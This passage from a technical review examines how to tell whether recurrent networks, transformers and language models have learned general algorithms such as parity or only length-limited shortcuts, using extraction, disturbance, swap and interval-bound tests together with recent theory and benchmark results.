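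A smaller grouping distance of 0.005 exposes the leak. Strings of up to 10 symbols give 21 states and strings of up to 20 give 41, so the number of states grows with string length and the automaton isn't finite. But even this check would miss a slower leak. A memory that loses 0.01% at each step still has 37% of its starting value after 10,000 symbols, and with the same read-out it fails only at about step 23,000. It would pass van Rossem and Saxe's longest test and look like a two-state automaton at their grouping distance of 1% of the hidden states' standard deviation.

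The transitions can also be wrong. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes that the method of Weiss and colleagues uses a single sample from each region of hidden states to determine the transitions for the whole region. Other hidden states in the region may have different transitions.

### Kolen's two warnings

Kolen warned in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that extracting automata from a network can produce illusory ones, because hidden states that lie close together may still lead to different outputs later.

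Kolen's example is a network of three tanh units that receives no input and outputs A or B depending on the sign of its first unit. Kolen started it from 1,000 hidden states within 0.01 of a single point. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and after 50 steps they had spread across the network's whole range. An extraction program would probably have grouped the starting points into one state. Smaller groups would only delay the separation, because the distances between points grow exponentially.

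A parity network that still works at length 10,000 is unlikely to have this kind of instability, which would have magnified even tiny errors. If extraction fails on such a network, a slow leak is a more plausible cause.

The second warning concerns coarse measurement. Suppose a point moves around a circle at a steady speed, and an observer records at regular intervals whether it is on the left (l) or the right (r). The record consists of runs of l's and r's, and the lengths of neighbouring runs differ by at most one. Across all speeds, these pairs of runs form a context-free language, which no finite automaton can recognize. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same motion gives a context-sensitive language, which requires an even more powerful kind of machine. Kolen concludes that the researcher's choice of measurement determines what kind of machine the system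 appears to be.

Blair and Pollack leave less to the researcher's choice, because they group hidden states by the network's outputs. They start with two groups, the states that the network accepts and those it rejects. They then split each group according to which groups its members enter after a 0 and after a 1, and repeat. They prove that if the splitting reaches a point where each symbol takes each group into only one group, the resulting automaton matches the network exactly. For a correct parity network, the first two groups already meet this condition.

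The proof requires the complete set of reachable hidden states, which Blair and Pollack could only approximate. They placed a grid of 200 × 200 points over the hidden states of their two-unit networks, then one of 500 × 500. If a network is a finite automaton, the number of states should settle as the grid gets finer. One network had 7,123 states on the coarser grid and 39,200 on the finer one, but after more training it had three on both. Another had 21 states on the coarser grid and 7 on the finer one, so the coarser grid had created the more complicated automaton. Blair and Pollack regard these results as strong evidence but not proof.

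### Disturbing the hidden state

Introducing an error is a direct way to test whether a network corrects it. In the noise test described earlier, Chung and colleagues ran each network twice on the same 200 symbols, added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01) to one run at step 20, and tracked the distance between the runs.

In the noise-correcting memory, a small disturbance shrinks to about 0.01% of its original size within five steps. In the exact memory, it stays the same size. In the leaking memory, 61% of it remains after 50 steps.

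The last result could look like slow error correction, but s itself has shrunk by the same proportion, so the error is as large relative to the memory as before. The experimenter therefore also needs to measure the distance between the hidden states for "even" and "odd". Chung and colleagues combine the two measurements in a ratio,

q = R / M,

where R is the average distance of hidden states from the centre of their class and M is the smallest distance between the centres of two classes. They measure both distances after the final linear layer, which turns hidden states into answers. The half-distance threshold that predicted failures in the three-object task is q = ½, but the affine models lasted somewhat longer than it suggests. At the greatest length each one passed, the median q was 0.97, so the spread within a class was about as large as the distance between classes.

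Parity allows a quicker version of the test. Reading two ones should return a network to its earlier state, so we can start the network from two nearby hidden states, feed it two ones from each, and measure how much the gap between the states changes. The gap shrinks to about 3% of its original size in the noise-correcting memory and 98% in the leaking one, and it stays at 100% in the exact one. Chung and colleagues found values near 100% in two affine networks that pass parity at length 1,000, which supports their view that these networks succeed without correcting errors.

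The direction of the disturbance matters too. In a network with 100 units, random noise is mostly perpendicular to the line that joins "even" and "odd", so it mainly tests whether the network removes harmless errors. Chung and colleagues found that the hidden states of two affine models at first spread mostly in harmless directions. Near the length at which the models failed, the spread became larger in the directions that separate the states. An experimenter should therefore also push the hidden state straight from "even" towards "odd", with disturbances of several sizes.

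Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks, which use ReLU, might well pass this test. Chung and colleagues tried several activation functions in a simple recurrent network on the three-object task, and both ReLU and tanh passed at length 1,000. Two functions that only rescale the whole hidden state failed, although they are nonlinear. These results show that a ReLU network can learn a solution that still works at length 1,000, but they don't show that the parity networks correct errors.

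Passing the test doesn't prove that the network has learned parity either. Small disturbances can also disappear in a tree network that fails at length 11, if its hidden states have regions around them, as in the hand-built version that tolerates noise of almost 0.1.

### Swapping hidden states

The swap test from the first section replaces the hidden state in one run with that of another and checks whether later answers follow the new state. Swapping the entire hidden state of a recurrent network adds nothing to an ordinary test, because the network then answers as if it had read the other string.

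Swapping only part of a network's state can show which part causes an error. The step counter stores parity in a unit s and the number of symbols read in a unit c, and it reverses its answers on strings longer than ten symbols. An ordinary test at length 11 would find the error but not its cause. If we instead copy the value of c from a ten-symbol string into a run that has read three symbols, then feed in a fourth, the answer is wrong. Swapping only s between two three-symbol strings doesn't cause such an error, so the fault must come from the count.

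A trained network may not have one unit for parity and another for length, so the researcher has to propose a map from the hidden state to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that any network can match any algorithm perfectly if this map can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments with complicated maps, even networks with random weights gave the predicted answer in over 80% of swaps.

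For example, suppose a random network has a different hidden state for every string. The hidden state then determines the string, and therefore its parity. A sufficiently complicated map can calculate the parity from the hidden state even though the network hasn't calculated it.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem, but it can reject networks that work. For example, a linear map wouldn't recover the parity from the plain counter's hidden state, because whether the total is odd or even isn't a linear function of the total.

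A successful swap also doesn't rule out other algorithms, as Méloux and colleagues showed with an XOR network. For length generalization, this ambiguity doesn't matter if all the candidate algorithms work at every length, but it does if one computes parity and another computes it only up to a cap.

### Proving that regions map into each other

Interval bounds can prove that a network is correct at every length. To compute them, we follow a range of hidden states instead of a single one. This is easy for a tanh unit because tanh is increasing, so its values at the ends of an interval bound its values in between.

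Suppose the noise at each step of the noise-correcting memory is at most 0.1. If we take [0.8, 1.1] as the "even" region, reading a 0 can never take s out of it. A 0 maps this interval to [0.922, 0.976], and noise widens the result to [0.82, 1.08], which is still inside the region. The interval [0.9, 1] is too narrow, even though s usually lies there after short strings with an even number of ones. A 0 maps it to [0.947, 0.964], which noise widens to about [0.85, 1.06], past both ends of the interval.

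The other three transitions follow by symmetry, with [−1.1, −0.8] as the "odd" region. By the earlier induction, the network is correct on every string, even with this noise at every step.

The same calculation separates the other networks. In the leaking memory, reading a 0 moves the lower edge of any "even" region from a to 0.99a, which is outside the region, so no trapping region exists. In the exact memory, the intervals map exactly onto each other, which proves that the network is correct without noise, but even a little noise takes s out of the region. For the hand-built tree, the method can prove that the regions map into each other and that the transition at the eleventh symbol is wrong.

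Interval bounds become less useful in large networks. Suppose two units always hold the same value, somewhere between 0.8 and 1.1, and the update depends on their difference. The true difference is zero, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and allows any difference from −0.3 to 0.3. The bounds may then be too wide to fit inside the next region even if the network is correct, so a failed check doesn't show that the network is wrong.

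Splitting each region into smaller boxes tightens the bounds, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of units. Dividing each unit's range into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for two units and 10^100 for the 100 units in van Rossem and Saxe's network. Blair and Pollack's grid has the same problem, and they don't claim their method is efficient in higher dimensions. For a 100-unit network, a proof would probably need regions defined in the few directions in which the hidden states vary.

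### What the four networks should show

The table compares the predicted results. Entries marked with an asterisk are calculated from the networks' rules alone. Experiments on similar trained networks also support the other entries. Van Rossem and Saxe ran the experiments for the tree, and Chung and colleagues ran those for the disturbances.

| Test | Tree | Leaking memory | Noise-correcting memory | Exact memory |
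|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, grouping distance 0.02 | A tree of separate states | The parity automaton* | The parity automaton* | The parity automaton* |
| Extraction, grouping distance 0.005 | A tree of separate states | More states for longer strings* | The parity automaton* | The parity automaton* |
| One small disturbance | Disappears* | Shrinks along with the memory | Shrinks while the memory stays | Persists |
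| Swapping in a state with the same parity from a string of another length | Later answers can change* | Answers change on long strings* | Answers never change* | Answers never change* |
| Interval bounds | Regions hold, but a transition is wrong* | No trapping regions* | Regions hold despite noise* | Regions hold only without noise* |

Coarse extraction can't distinguish the leaking memory from the two correct networks. A disturbance test can't distinguish the tree from the noise-correcting memory without a test of the transitions as well. Of the five tests, only interval bounds give a different result for each network, but they are the hardest to apply to a trained network.

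### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Sometimes researchers can identify an algorithm in a network's weights. The best-known example is addition modulo 113, the task Liu and Lu used with wrong labels. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on about 30% of the possible pairs. The network first memorizes those pairs and does no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs suddenly rises to nearly 100%.

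Around the same time, a trigonometric method appears in the weights. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, so that adding numbers corresponds to adding angles. For a frequency k, the angle for a is w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle and combines them using identities such as

cos(w_k(a + b)) = cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b) − sin(w_k a) sin(w_k b).

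It then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

Σ cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

where the sum runs over a handful of frequencies. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. With only the frequency k = 1, the neighbouring wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hardly any lower. Adding the frequencies 20 and 45 raises the score of the right answer to 3 but lowers that of its neighbour to 0.64, because its cosines no longer agree.

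Researchers confirmed these steps by removing parts of the network and observing the effect. This is good evidence that training can replace memorized answers with a procedure, and it is consistent with the waves that Liu and Lu found.

However, the set of inputs is fixed, as with Liu and Lu's networks, so length generalization cannot be tested. A complete table of answers would match the trigonometric method on every input.

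### Does deep learning find programs?

Furman uses modular addition as evidence in a broader argument that deep learning works by searching for simple programs built from reusable parts. He also cites InceptionV1, an image classifier whose dog-head detector draws on detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. In a 2017 experiment he cites, the same kind of network generalized well when its training images had correct labels but could only memorize them when the labels were random. This is expected if training tends to find simple programs, because no simple program fits random labels.

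Furman presents this as a hypothesis and acknowledges several gaps. Clean examples like modular addition are rare, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is known to drive the change in modular addition. There is also no precise definition of a program in a space of continuous weights. If the weights change smoothly from one program to another, there is no obvious point where the first ends and the second begins.

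In the discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that a neural network is already a program and that only the function it computes matters for generalization, so a lookup table and the trigonometric method generalize equally well if they give the same answers. Furman replied that two networks that compute the same function can still respond differently to the next training update. Success at length generalization depends only on the answers, but the mechanism is still evidence about how the network will answer on strings that nobody has tested.

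A commenter also offered parity as a counterexample, describing a task that combines several simple image classifications with XOR. Without training signals for the individual classifications, the network could learn the task with only about four of them, but with those signals it could handle 20. A compact program existed in both cases, yet gradient descent didn't always find it. Furman agreed that this is a real gap between gradient descent and an ideal learner, and gave pseudorandom functions as another example. A large enough network can represent such a function, but training can't find it in a reasonable time unless standard cryptography can be broken.

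Another commenter asked whether training's apparent preference for simplicity is really a preference for robustness. Furman largely agreed, because a simple program leaves many weights free to change without affecting the result. This argument resembles Murfet's and has the same limit. A compact rule doesn't necessarily work at every length, as the leaking memory shows.

### How quickly a network learns related tasks

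In *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, Morrison (2024) proposes identifying algorithms without looking for their parts, because researchers have found such parts in only a few networks. Under this proposal, which algorithm a network implements depends on how quickly the network learns other tasks.

For example, 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) always give the same result. A network that doubles and then adds 2 needs one change to compute 4x + 2 but two to compute 4x + 4. A network that adds 1 and then doubles needs one change to compute 4x + 4, which equals 4(x + 1), but two to compute 4x + 2. A network that memorized its four training examples should be no faster at either.

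Morrison trained two small networks on the original task from different starting weights, then trained them further on six related tasks. One was faster at learning tasks like 4x + 4 and the other at learning tasks like 4x + 2, so by this definition they had learned different algorithms.

To apply this test to parity, we could retrain a network to compute whether the number of zeros is odd or even. A two-state network only needs to swap the roles of the two symbols. A tree has to change its answer for all 682 strings of odd length up to 9, so retraining it should take longer. But a leaking memory or a capped counter could also swap the two symbols easily, and would still fail on long strings.

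## What do transformers and large language models learn?

The argument that a recurrent network is correct at every length does not apply to a transformer. A recurrent network uses one update rule for every symbol, so four correct transitions are enough to compute parity on any string. A transformer processes all the symbols at once in a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, and attention lets each position draw on others. It has no single rule that updates a state symbol by symbol, so it has no transitions to make stable. If a 12-layer transformer used one layer for each symbol, it could process only 12 symbols.

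In the transformer, errors pass through only 12 layers, whether the string has 10 symbols or 10,000, so they can't build up over thousands of updates. But in a longer string, counts grow, averages cover more symbols, and relevant symbols may be further apart, so a transformer trained on short strings has to handle values inside each layer that didn't occur in training.

### Two shortcuts for parity

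Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how a shallow transformer can simulate an automaton. They define a "shortcut" as a family of networks, one for each length T, that simulate the automaton exactly on strings of length T with far fewer than T layers. The definition allows a different network for each length, so the network for length T may not work on longer strings.

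A single transformer layer can compute parity with a shortcut. If attention gives every position equal weight, it averages the symbols, which gives 0.6 for the string 0 1 1 0 1. Multiplying by the length gives three ones, and the rest of the layer turns 3 into "odd". Ordinary units have to learn this answer separately for each count, much like a lookup table. A unit that computed cos(πk) would give 1 for every even count k and −1 for every odd one, but standard transformers have no such units.

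The table is reliable only for counts that are common in training. Liu and colleagues trained networks on random strings of 100 symbols, half of them ones on average. Fewer than one such string in a million contains 75 or more ones, and training used at most a million strings, so counts that high probably never appeared. The table is therefore unreliable for a string of 100 ones, even though the training strings were just as long, while the two-state automaton processes it like any other string.

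For each of 19 automata, the best of 20 transformer training runs got more than 99% of the answers right on new strings of length 100. On parity, however, accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from one half, and it was poor on strings whose number of ones was rare in training. The transformers also failed on longer strings. Randomly shifting the position codes during training, to cover those needed for longer strings, helped but didn't solve the problem. An LSTM made no errors in any of these tests. These results favour the view that the transformers learned a tolerant shortcut, which works for any arrangement of the ones as long as their number was common in training.

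The other kind of shortcut works for every automaton. It treats each symbol as an action, so in parity a 1 means "switch" and a 0 means "keep". The first layer combines neighbouring actions in pairs (two switches make a keep), the second combines pairs into fours, and so on. Three layers cover eight symbols and seven layers cover 128. A seven-layer network could learn this procedure perfectly and still fail at length 129, because it would need another layer to include the first symbol in its final answer.

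### Why functions that depend on every symbol are hard

Averaging creates another problem for parity. If a layer averages 1,000 symbols, flipping one of them changes the average by only 0.001 but must reverse the answer. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, worked out what this implies for the weights. They measure a function's average sensitivity, as_n(f), which is the number of symbols whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. It is n for parity, about 0.8√n for majority, and 1 for a function that returns the first symbol.

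A transformer can magnify a small difference with large weights or through layer normalization, a standard step that rescales the activations at each position to a fixed spread. If the activations are nearly equal, the rescaling multiplies their differences by a large factor, which Hahn and Rofin call blowup. They proved that

C · E[Blowup²] ≥ as_n(f) / √(n log n) − H/n,

where C grows with the size of the weights, H is the number of attention heads (parallel attention units in a layer), and E is the average over random strings. For parity, the first term on the right is about 12 at length 1,000 and 33 at length 10,000. For majority it stays below 1. A transformer with fixed weights therefore needs more and more magnification to compute parity on longer strings.

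The same magnification applies to errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that even a tiny random change to the weights of a sufficiently wide parity transformer ruins its answers once strings are long enough. With answers of 1 and −1, the expected squared change in the output approaches at least as_n(f)/n, apart from a term that is small in wide networks. For parity this ratio is 1, the same as if every output moved to 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority the ratio shrinks to zero as strings get longer.

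The hand-built recurrent parity network does not have this weakness. In a transformer, however, favoring robust weights steers training away from the parity algorithm. Transformer solutions that tolerate small weight changes compute functions whose output stays the same under most single-bit flips of the input, whereas parity changes with every flip.

The experiments fit this account. Hahn and Rofin trained separate transformers on strings of each length from 4 to 30 and measured how much small random weight changes altered their outputs. The effect grew steadily with length when the target was parity. It was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew when the target was majority, the first symbol or the average of the symbols. They also trained transformers on part of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, with labels from a random function. Across the full set of strings, the trained networks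 computed functions that were less sensitive than the true one.

The theorem does not specify a length at which a transformer must fail, and it describes the available solutions rather than how training proceeds. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, a 2024 paper on the limits of what transformers can learn, predicts that an ordinary transformer can learn parity if it mostly ignores position, because its first layer then roughly averages the inputs. That would be consistent with Hahn and Rofin, whose networks learned parity at fixed lengths.

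### Transformers and recurrent networks on the same tasks

*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs on 18 languages. Each network had five layers and about 64,000 weights. The networks trained on 10,000 strings of at most 40 symbols and were tested on strings of up to 500. On average, half of the test strings belonged to the language, so guessing scored about 50%.

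Each entry in the table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, followed by the best accuracy from 40 runs. For the best runs, the experimenters also used strings of up to 80 symbols to decide when to stop training and which version to keep.

| Language | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 56%, 60% | 71%, 100% | 90%, 100% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 69%, 88% | 100%, 100% | 98%, 100% |
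| Repetitions of 01 | 72%, 86% | 97%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Brackets nested up to three deep | 70%, 82% | 95%, 100% | 91%, 98% |
| Even pairs | 99%, 100% | 60%, 100% | 83%, 100% |
| Majority | 97%, 100% | 90%, 95% | 95%, 100% |

About 8% of the test strings were no longer than the training strings. A network that was perfect on those and at chance on the rest would score 54%, so the transformers' 56% on parity suggests almost no length generalization. The LSTMs averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 20 points, as would happen if eight runs were perfect and two were at chance. This pattern suggests that the successful LSTMs learned an algorithm, but it also shows that the architecture doesn't guarantee one.

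In the "even pairs" task, a string belongs to the language if the number of changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 is even. Although this is a parity condition, a network can check it without counting, because the number is even exactly when the first and last symbols are the same (or the string has fewer than two symbols). A transformer can look up the first symbol directly, whereas a recurrent network has to remember it for up to 500 steps. Comparing the two ends is correct at every length, so skipping steps doesn't by itself make a solution unreliable.

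The transformers had particular trouble with strings that were one or two edits away from belonging to a language. On repetitions of 01 and on nested brackets, they made much larger errors on these strings than on strings that looked nothing like the language. This suggests that in both cases they learned a shortcut that accepts strings that are roughly right.

### Theories of which tasks extend

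Researchers have tried to predict which tasks transformers will be able to perform on inputs longer than those in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed that this generalization is likely when the task can be written as a short program in RASP-L, a language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Counting, sorting and copying a string without repeated symbols all have such programs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports no known RASP-L program for parity, addition or copying a string with repeats. The 2023 paper also used its conjecture to improve training and achieved the first strong length generalization on parity and addition by transformers trained from scratch.

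The 2024 paper instead uses transformers that repeat the same layers, like the models that tracked coloured balls, with more repetitions for harder problems. For parity, each pass could update the running answer with one more symbol. The network would again be repeating a single rule, so it could give correct answers at any length. The looped models generalized better than the standard designs in the paper's comparison.

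*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner that fits all strings up to some length and prefers simple transformers. If the task has a program in C-RASP, the small language for counting and comparing counts, the learner eventually finds a solution that also works on longer strings. It generalizes because of its preference for simplicity, without any training noise.

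No C-RASP program computes parity, as can be seen from strings of ones. In such a string, the condition "this symbol is a 1" holds everywhere, so its count rises by one at each position. A comparison such as "the count is at least 5" may change early on but eventually settles. The count of positions where that comparison holds then either rises by one at each position or stays the same, so comparisons that use this count settle too. A program contains finitely many comparisons, so its answer eventually stops changing, but the parity of a string of ones changes with every symbol.

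*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient test of whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program. Two of its example languages look almost the same. One consists of all strings made by joining copies of ab and aabb, and the other uses ab and bbaa.

In the first language, the string so far implicitly stores one bit that new symbols can overwrite. After a, the next symbol can be a or b, but after aab it must be b. From either situation, reading ba leads to the first and reading baab leads to the second. This is the flip-flop task that transformers had trouble with in the output tests, and C-RASP programs can't do it. In the second language, no symbol takes two different valid situations to the same one, so there is nothing to overwrite. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols kept working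 on longer strings of the second language but not of the first.

The prediction held up well across 125 regular languages. Transformers stayed almost perfectly accurate far beyond length 50 on languages with a C-RASP program, but their accuracy fell quickly on the others. For the languages with a program, this result favours a learned algorithm. Yang and colleagues used the settings that did best on the longest strings for each language and plotted the best successful run. The failures are therefore convincing, but the successes show only that training can find a general solution, not how often it does.

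*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) applied the same theory to copying and retrieval. When the task is to retrieve the symbol to the right of a given symbol, the theory guarantees length generalization if the given symbol appears only once. If it appears several times, the guarantee depends on which occurrence the task specifies.

The predictions look less secure on much longer inputs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests sequences with up to 64,000 changes of state. It sorts tasks into four levels by how a program changes its variables. At the first level, a variable is set once and keeps its value. At the second, new values can overwrite old ones. At the third, a variable's new value can depend on its old one, as in x = x + 5. Parity is a task at this level. At the fourth, variables can take each other's values, as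 when x and y swap.

Transformers trained on these tasks failed to generalize even at the first level, although every regular language at that level has a C-RASP program. This doesn't contradict the theory, whose guarantee is for an idealized learner with long enough training strings, but ordinary training evidently doesn't always achieve the generalization that is possible in theory. Models with recurrent layers generalized fully on the first three levels and partly on the fourth.

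Some of those recurrent models succeeded at the third level even though an earlier theorem had ruled out parity for their type. That theorem assumed exact arithmetic. The 2026 paper proves that a recurrent model of this type can tell even lengths from odd ones if its arithmetic rounds in a suitable way, with the rounding serving as part of the algorithm.

### Writing the state down

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it can perform more steps in sequence by writing out intermediate results, known as a chain of thought or scratchpad. For the string 1101, it could write the running parities 1 0 0 1. Each new parity depends only on the previous parity and one input symbol, so the written text serves as the hidden state. Choosing a whole symbol at each step also discards small errors, much as rounding does in the counter.

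A scratchpad removes the sensitivity problem. Hahn and Rofin proved that, with a scratchpad, the sensitivity of each step stays bounded however long the string is. In their experiments, parity transformers with a scratchpad were still insensitive to small weight changes at lengths of around 300. Liu and colleagues combined a scratchpad with a preference for recent positions, and their transformers then computed parity without errors on strings longer than those in training. Both results support the view that the transformers learned an algorithm, although the training data included the algorithm's steps.

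Writing out steps doesn't always work, because the model also has to find the right input symbol for each step. To write the fifth parity, it must look back about 50 positions if the string has 50 symbols, and about 100 if it has 100.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) avoided this search with a different format in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. The model writes E (even) for zero ones, then adds a mark for each 1 in the input, alternating between O (odd) and E. It stops once there are more marks than ones, and the last mark is the answer. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes E O E O, so the answer is odd. The model only has to compare the number of marks with the number of ones, which a C-RASP program can do.

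Transformers with 25 million weights, trained on parity strings of up to 30 symbols, failed on longer strings in the ordinary format. With the new format, they worked on strings of up to 60 symbols, the longest tested. These results are for the best three of seven seeds, and the range is modest. At length 10,000 the model would have to tell 5,000 marks from 5,001, which may be difficult for the same reason that parity is. The experiment suggests that the model learned a procedure that is general within the range tested, and it shows that the written format can determine whether a model learns one.

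For harder tasks, Kraus and colleagues gave each position its own label, such as a number, that the model could repeat to refer back to that position. They proved that with an unlimited supply of labels, their idealized learner can extend any computation to longer inputs. With a fixed set of symbols and standard position codes, written steps can't guarantee this for problems outside TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve by counting. Tracking five objects as they change places is probably outside TC⁰. On that task, labels alone let trained transformers handle inputs up to 1.7 times the training length, and also recording each change of value improved the results further.

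### Errors in the written steps

A written state can still be wrong, and in parity a single error carries forward just as it does in a hidden state. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can reread the input and recompute the state, but only if it has learned to check for errors.

In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) studied errors in the step-by-step solutions used to train language models. They fine-tuned a 410-million-weight model on solutions to problems such as adding numbers of up to ten digits. In one condition, they changed digits at random after computing the whole solution, so an error in one line didn't affect the next. The model still learned addition perfectly when they changed about 70% of the digits in every training solution, and it failed only at 90%.

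The failure at 90% is to be expected if each changed digit becomes one of the nine others at random, because the right digit is then no more common than any wrong one and there is nothing left to learn. At 70%, the right digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong one about 8%.

In the other condition, an error changed a number during the computation and later steps used the wrong value. These errors did much more damage, even when there were fewer of them. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can normally check a step against several earlier ones, but that this stops working once an error has spread. Their results favour learning a rule over copying the training text, but the test problems were no longer than the training problems, so the results don't favour either explanation of length generalization.

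### Inside language models

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found the layer-by-layer tree in language models that they had trained or fine-tuned to predict the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements.

To identify the method, researchers ran a model on one sequence, then on a copy with a different first rearrangement. During the second run, they restored the original activations at the first few positions of one layer and measured how far the output moved back toward the original answer. When a model combines eight rearrangements in a tree, information about the first one reaches position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three, so the number of positions they need to restore doubles with each layer. If the model processed the rearrangements one at a time, that number would grow by only one per layer.

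The models consistently learned one of two methods. Some used the tree for everything. Others first determined whether the combined rearrangement amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the orders (60 of the 120 for five objects). They then used a tree to find the right order among the rest. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation in either group.

The first method is evidence for a learned algorithm, because it combines rearrangements in the same way throughout its range. With 12 layers that each double the stretch covered, that range is at most 4,096 rearrangements. The models had more trouble carrying out the second method reliably, and it sometimes did worse on long sequences. Li and colleagues suspect that its second stage relies on heuristics or memorization, which would make the method partly an algorithm and partly a shortcut. Which method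 a model learned depended largely on chance, although a suitable intermediate training task could steer it.

Arithmetic in language models looks less like an algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes it to a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple properties of a problem and raise the scores of matching answers. One neuron in the paper favours results between 4 and 6 and results that match the pattern 005. Such rules can work together. If one neuron favoured answers between 80 and 89 for 37 + 48 and another favoured answers that end in 5, together they would pick out 85 without either neuron adding the numbers.

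This finding favours the explanation that the model uses a noise-tolerant shortcut. If several neurons support the same answer, losing one may do little harm, so the model can be robust without a general procedure for addition. By contrast, the networks that add modulo 113 with waves use a few frequencies to get the right answer for every pair of inputs. A rule about answers between 80 and 89 doesn't help with a 12-digit sum unless the model can apply it separately to parts of the number.

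If a model had a single procedure for addition, we might expect it to use the same components for four-digit and eight-digit numbers. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested this in Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model. They gave it 1,000 addition problems for each combination of number lengths from one to eight digits, and its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. They then copied one attention head's output at a time from a run on one problem into a run on another, to see which heads restored the first problem's answer.

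The important attention heads fell into three groups, depending on whether the two numbers had the same number of digits, one of them had a single digit, or neither. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model switches between algorithms. Their evidence counts only weakly against a single general procedure, because a model could use one procedure for adding digits and different heads for finding digits at different distances. They also looked mainly at attention heads, assuming that the other parts of each layer mostly retrieve facts. The falling accuracy is simpler evidence that the model hadn't learned addition in general.

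### Long tasks and tools

Larger and newer models still lose accuracy on long state-tracking tasks. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests frontier Gemini, Claude and GPT models as well as networks trained on the tasks. The frontier models did well at the first two levels of its hierarchy, where variables keep a value or receive a new one. At the third and fourth levels, their accuracy fell sharply as sequences got longer, and it was close to zero on the hardest problems.

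Length would matter less if these models had learned to apply each update exactly. The results therefore suggest that they learned a procedure that has a limited range or accumulates errors, rather than a general algorithm. Their success at the second level is notable because overwriting is the flip-flop task, which lies outside C-RASP. Large models can evidently handle it over useful lengths, though there is no guarantee that they will at every length.

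A model that can run code can solve tasks like these easily. An interpreter can carry out x = x + 5 thousands of times without an error, so a wrong answer means that the model didn't run the program. A correct answer obtained by running code would show that the model can write the right program, which is a form of knowing the algorithm, but not that the network itself can carry out the steps.

In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2026) studied a case in between, where the tool supplies memory and the model does the computing. They first proved that models with a fixed amount of memory, such as Mamba, can't add numbers of every length, just as they can't copy sequences of every length. For example, the sum of two 1,000-digit numbers needs a state of over 3,300 bits. Writing out intermediate steps doesn't remove this limit, because such a model can't reread what it wrote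 and keeps only what fits in its state.

A tool removes this limit, but only if the model can use it repeatedly rather than once. For addition, the tool provides two pointers into the text. At each step, the model moves them one digit to the left, reads the two digits, works out their sum and the carry, and writes both down. A Mamba model trained on examples of this procedure with numbers of up to five digits could add numbers of 1,000 digits. Malach and colleagues proved that the same approach can work for any computable task of this kind, given suitable training examples.

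This result is clearer evidence of a learned algorithm than the other language-model results are. The tool doesn't do the addition, so the model must have learned a rule for digits and carries that still works after many more repetitions than it saw in training. But the training examples showed every step of that rule, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would discover it from answers alone.

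The benefit varied by task and design. Mamba's results on multiplication and logical reasoning were similar to those on addition, but it generalized less far on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. In a code-repair task with training projects of up to 16 files, a transformer did better than Mamba on small projects and when both could use the tool only once. Mamba did better on large projects after learning from agents that ran the code, changed a few files and ran it again.
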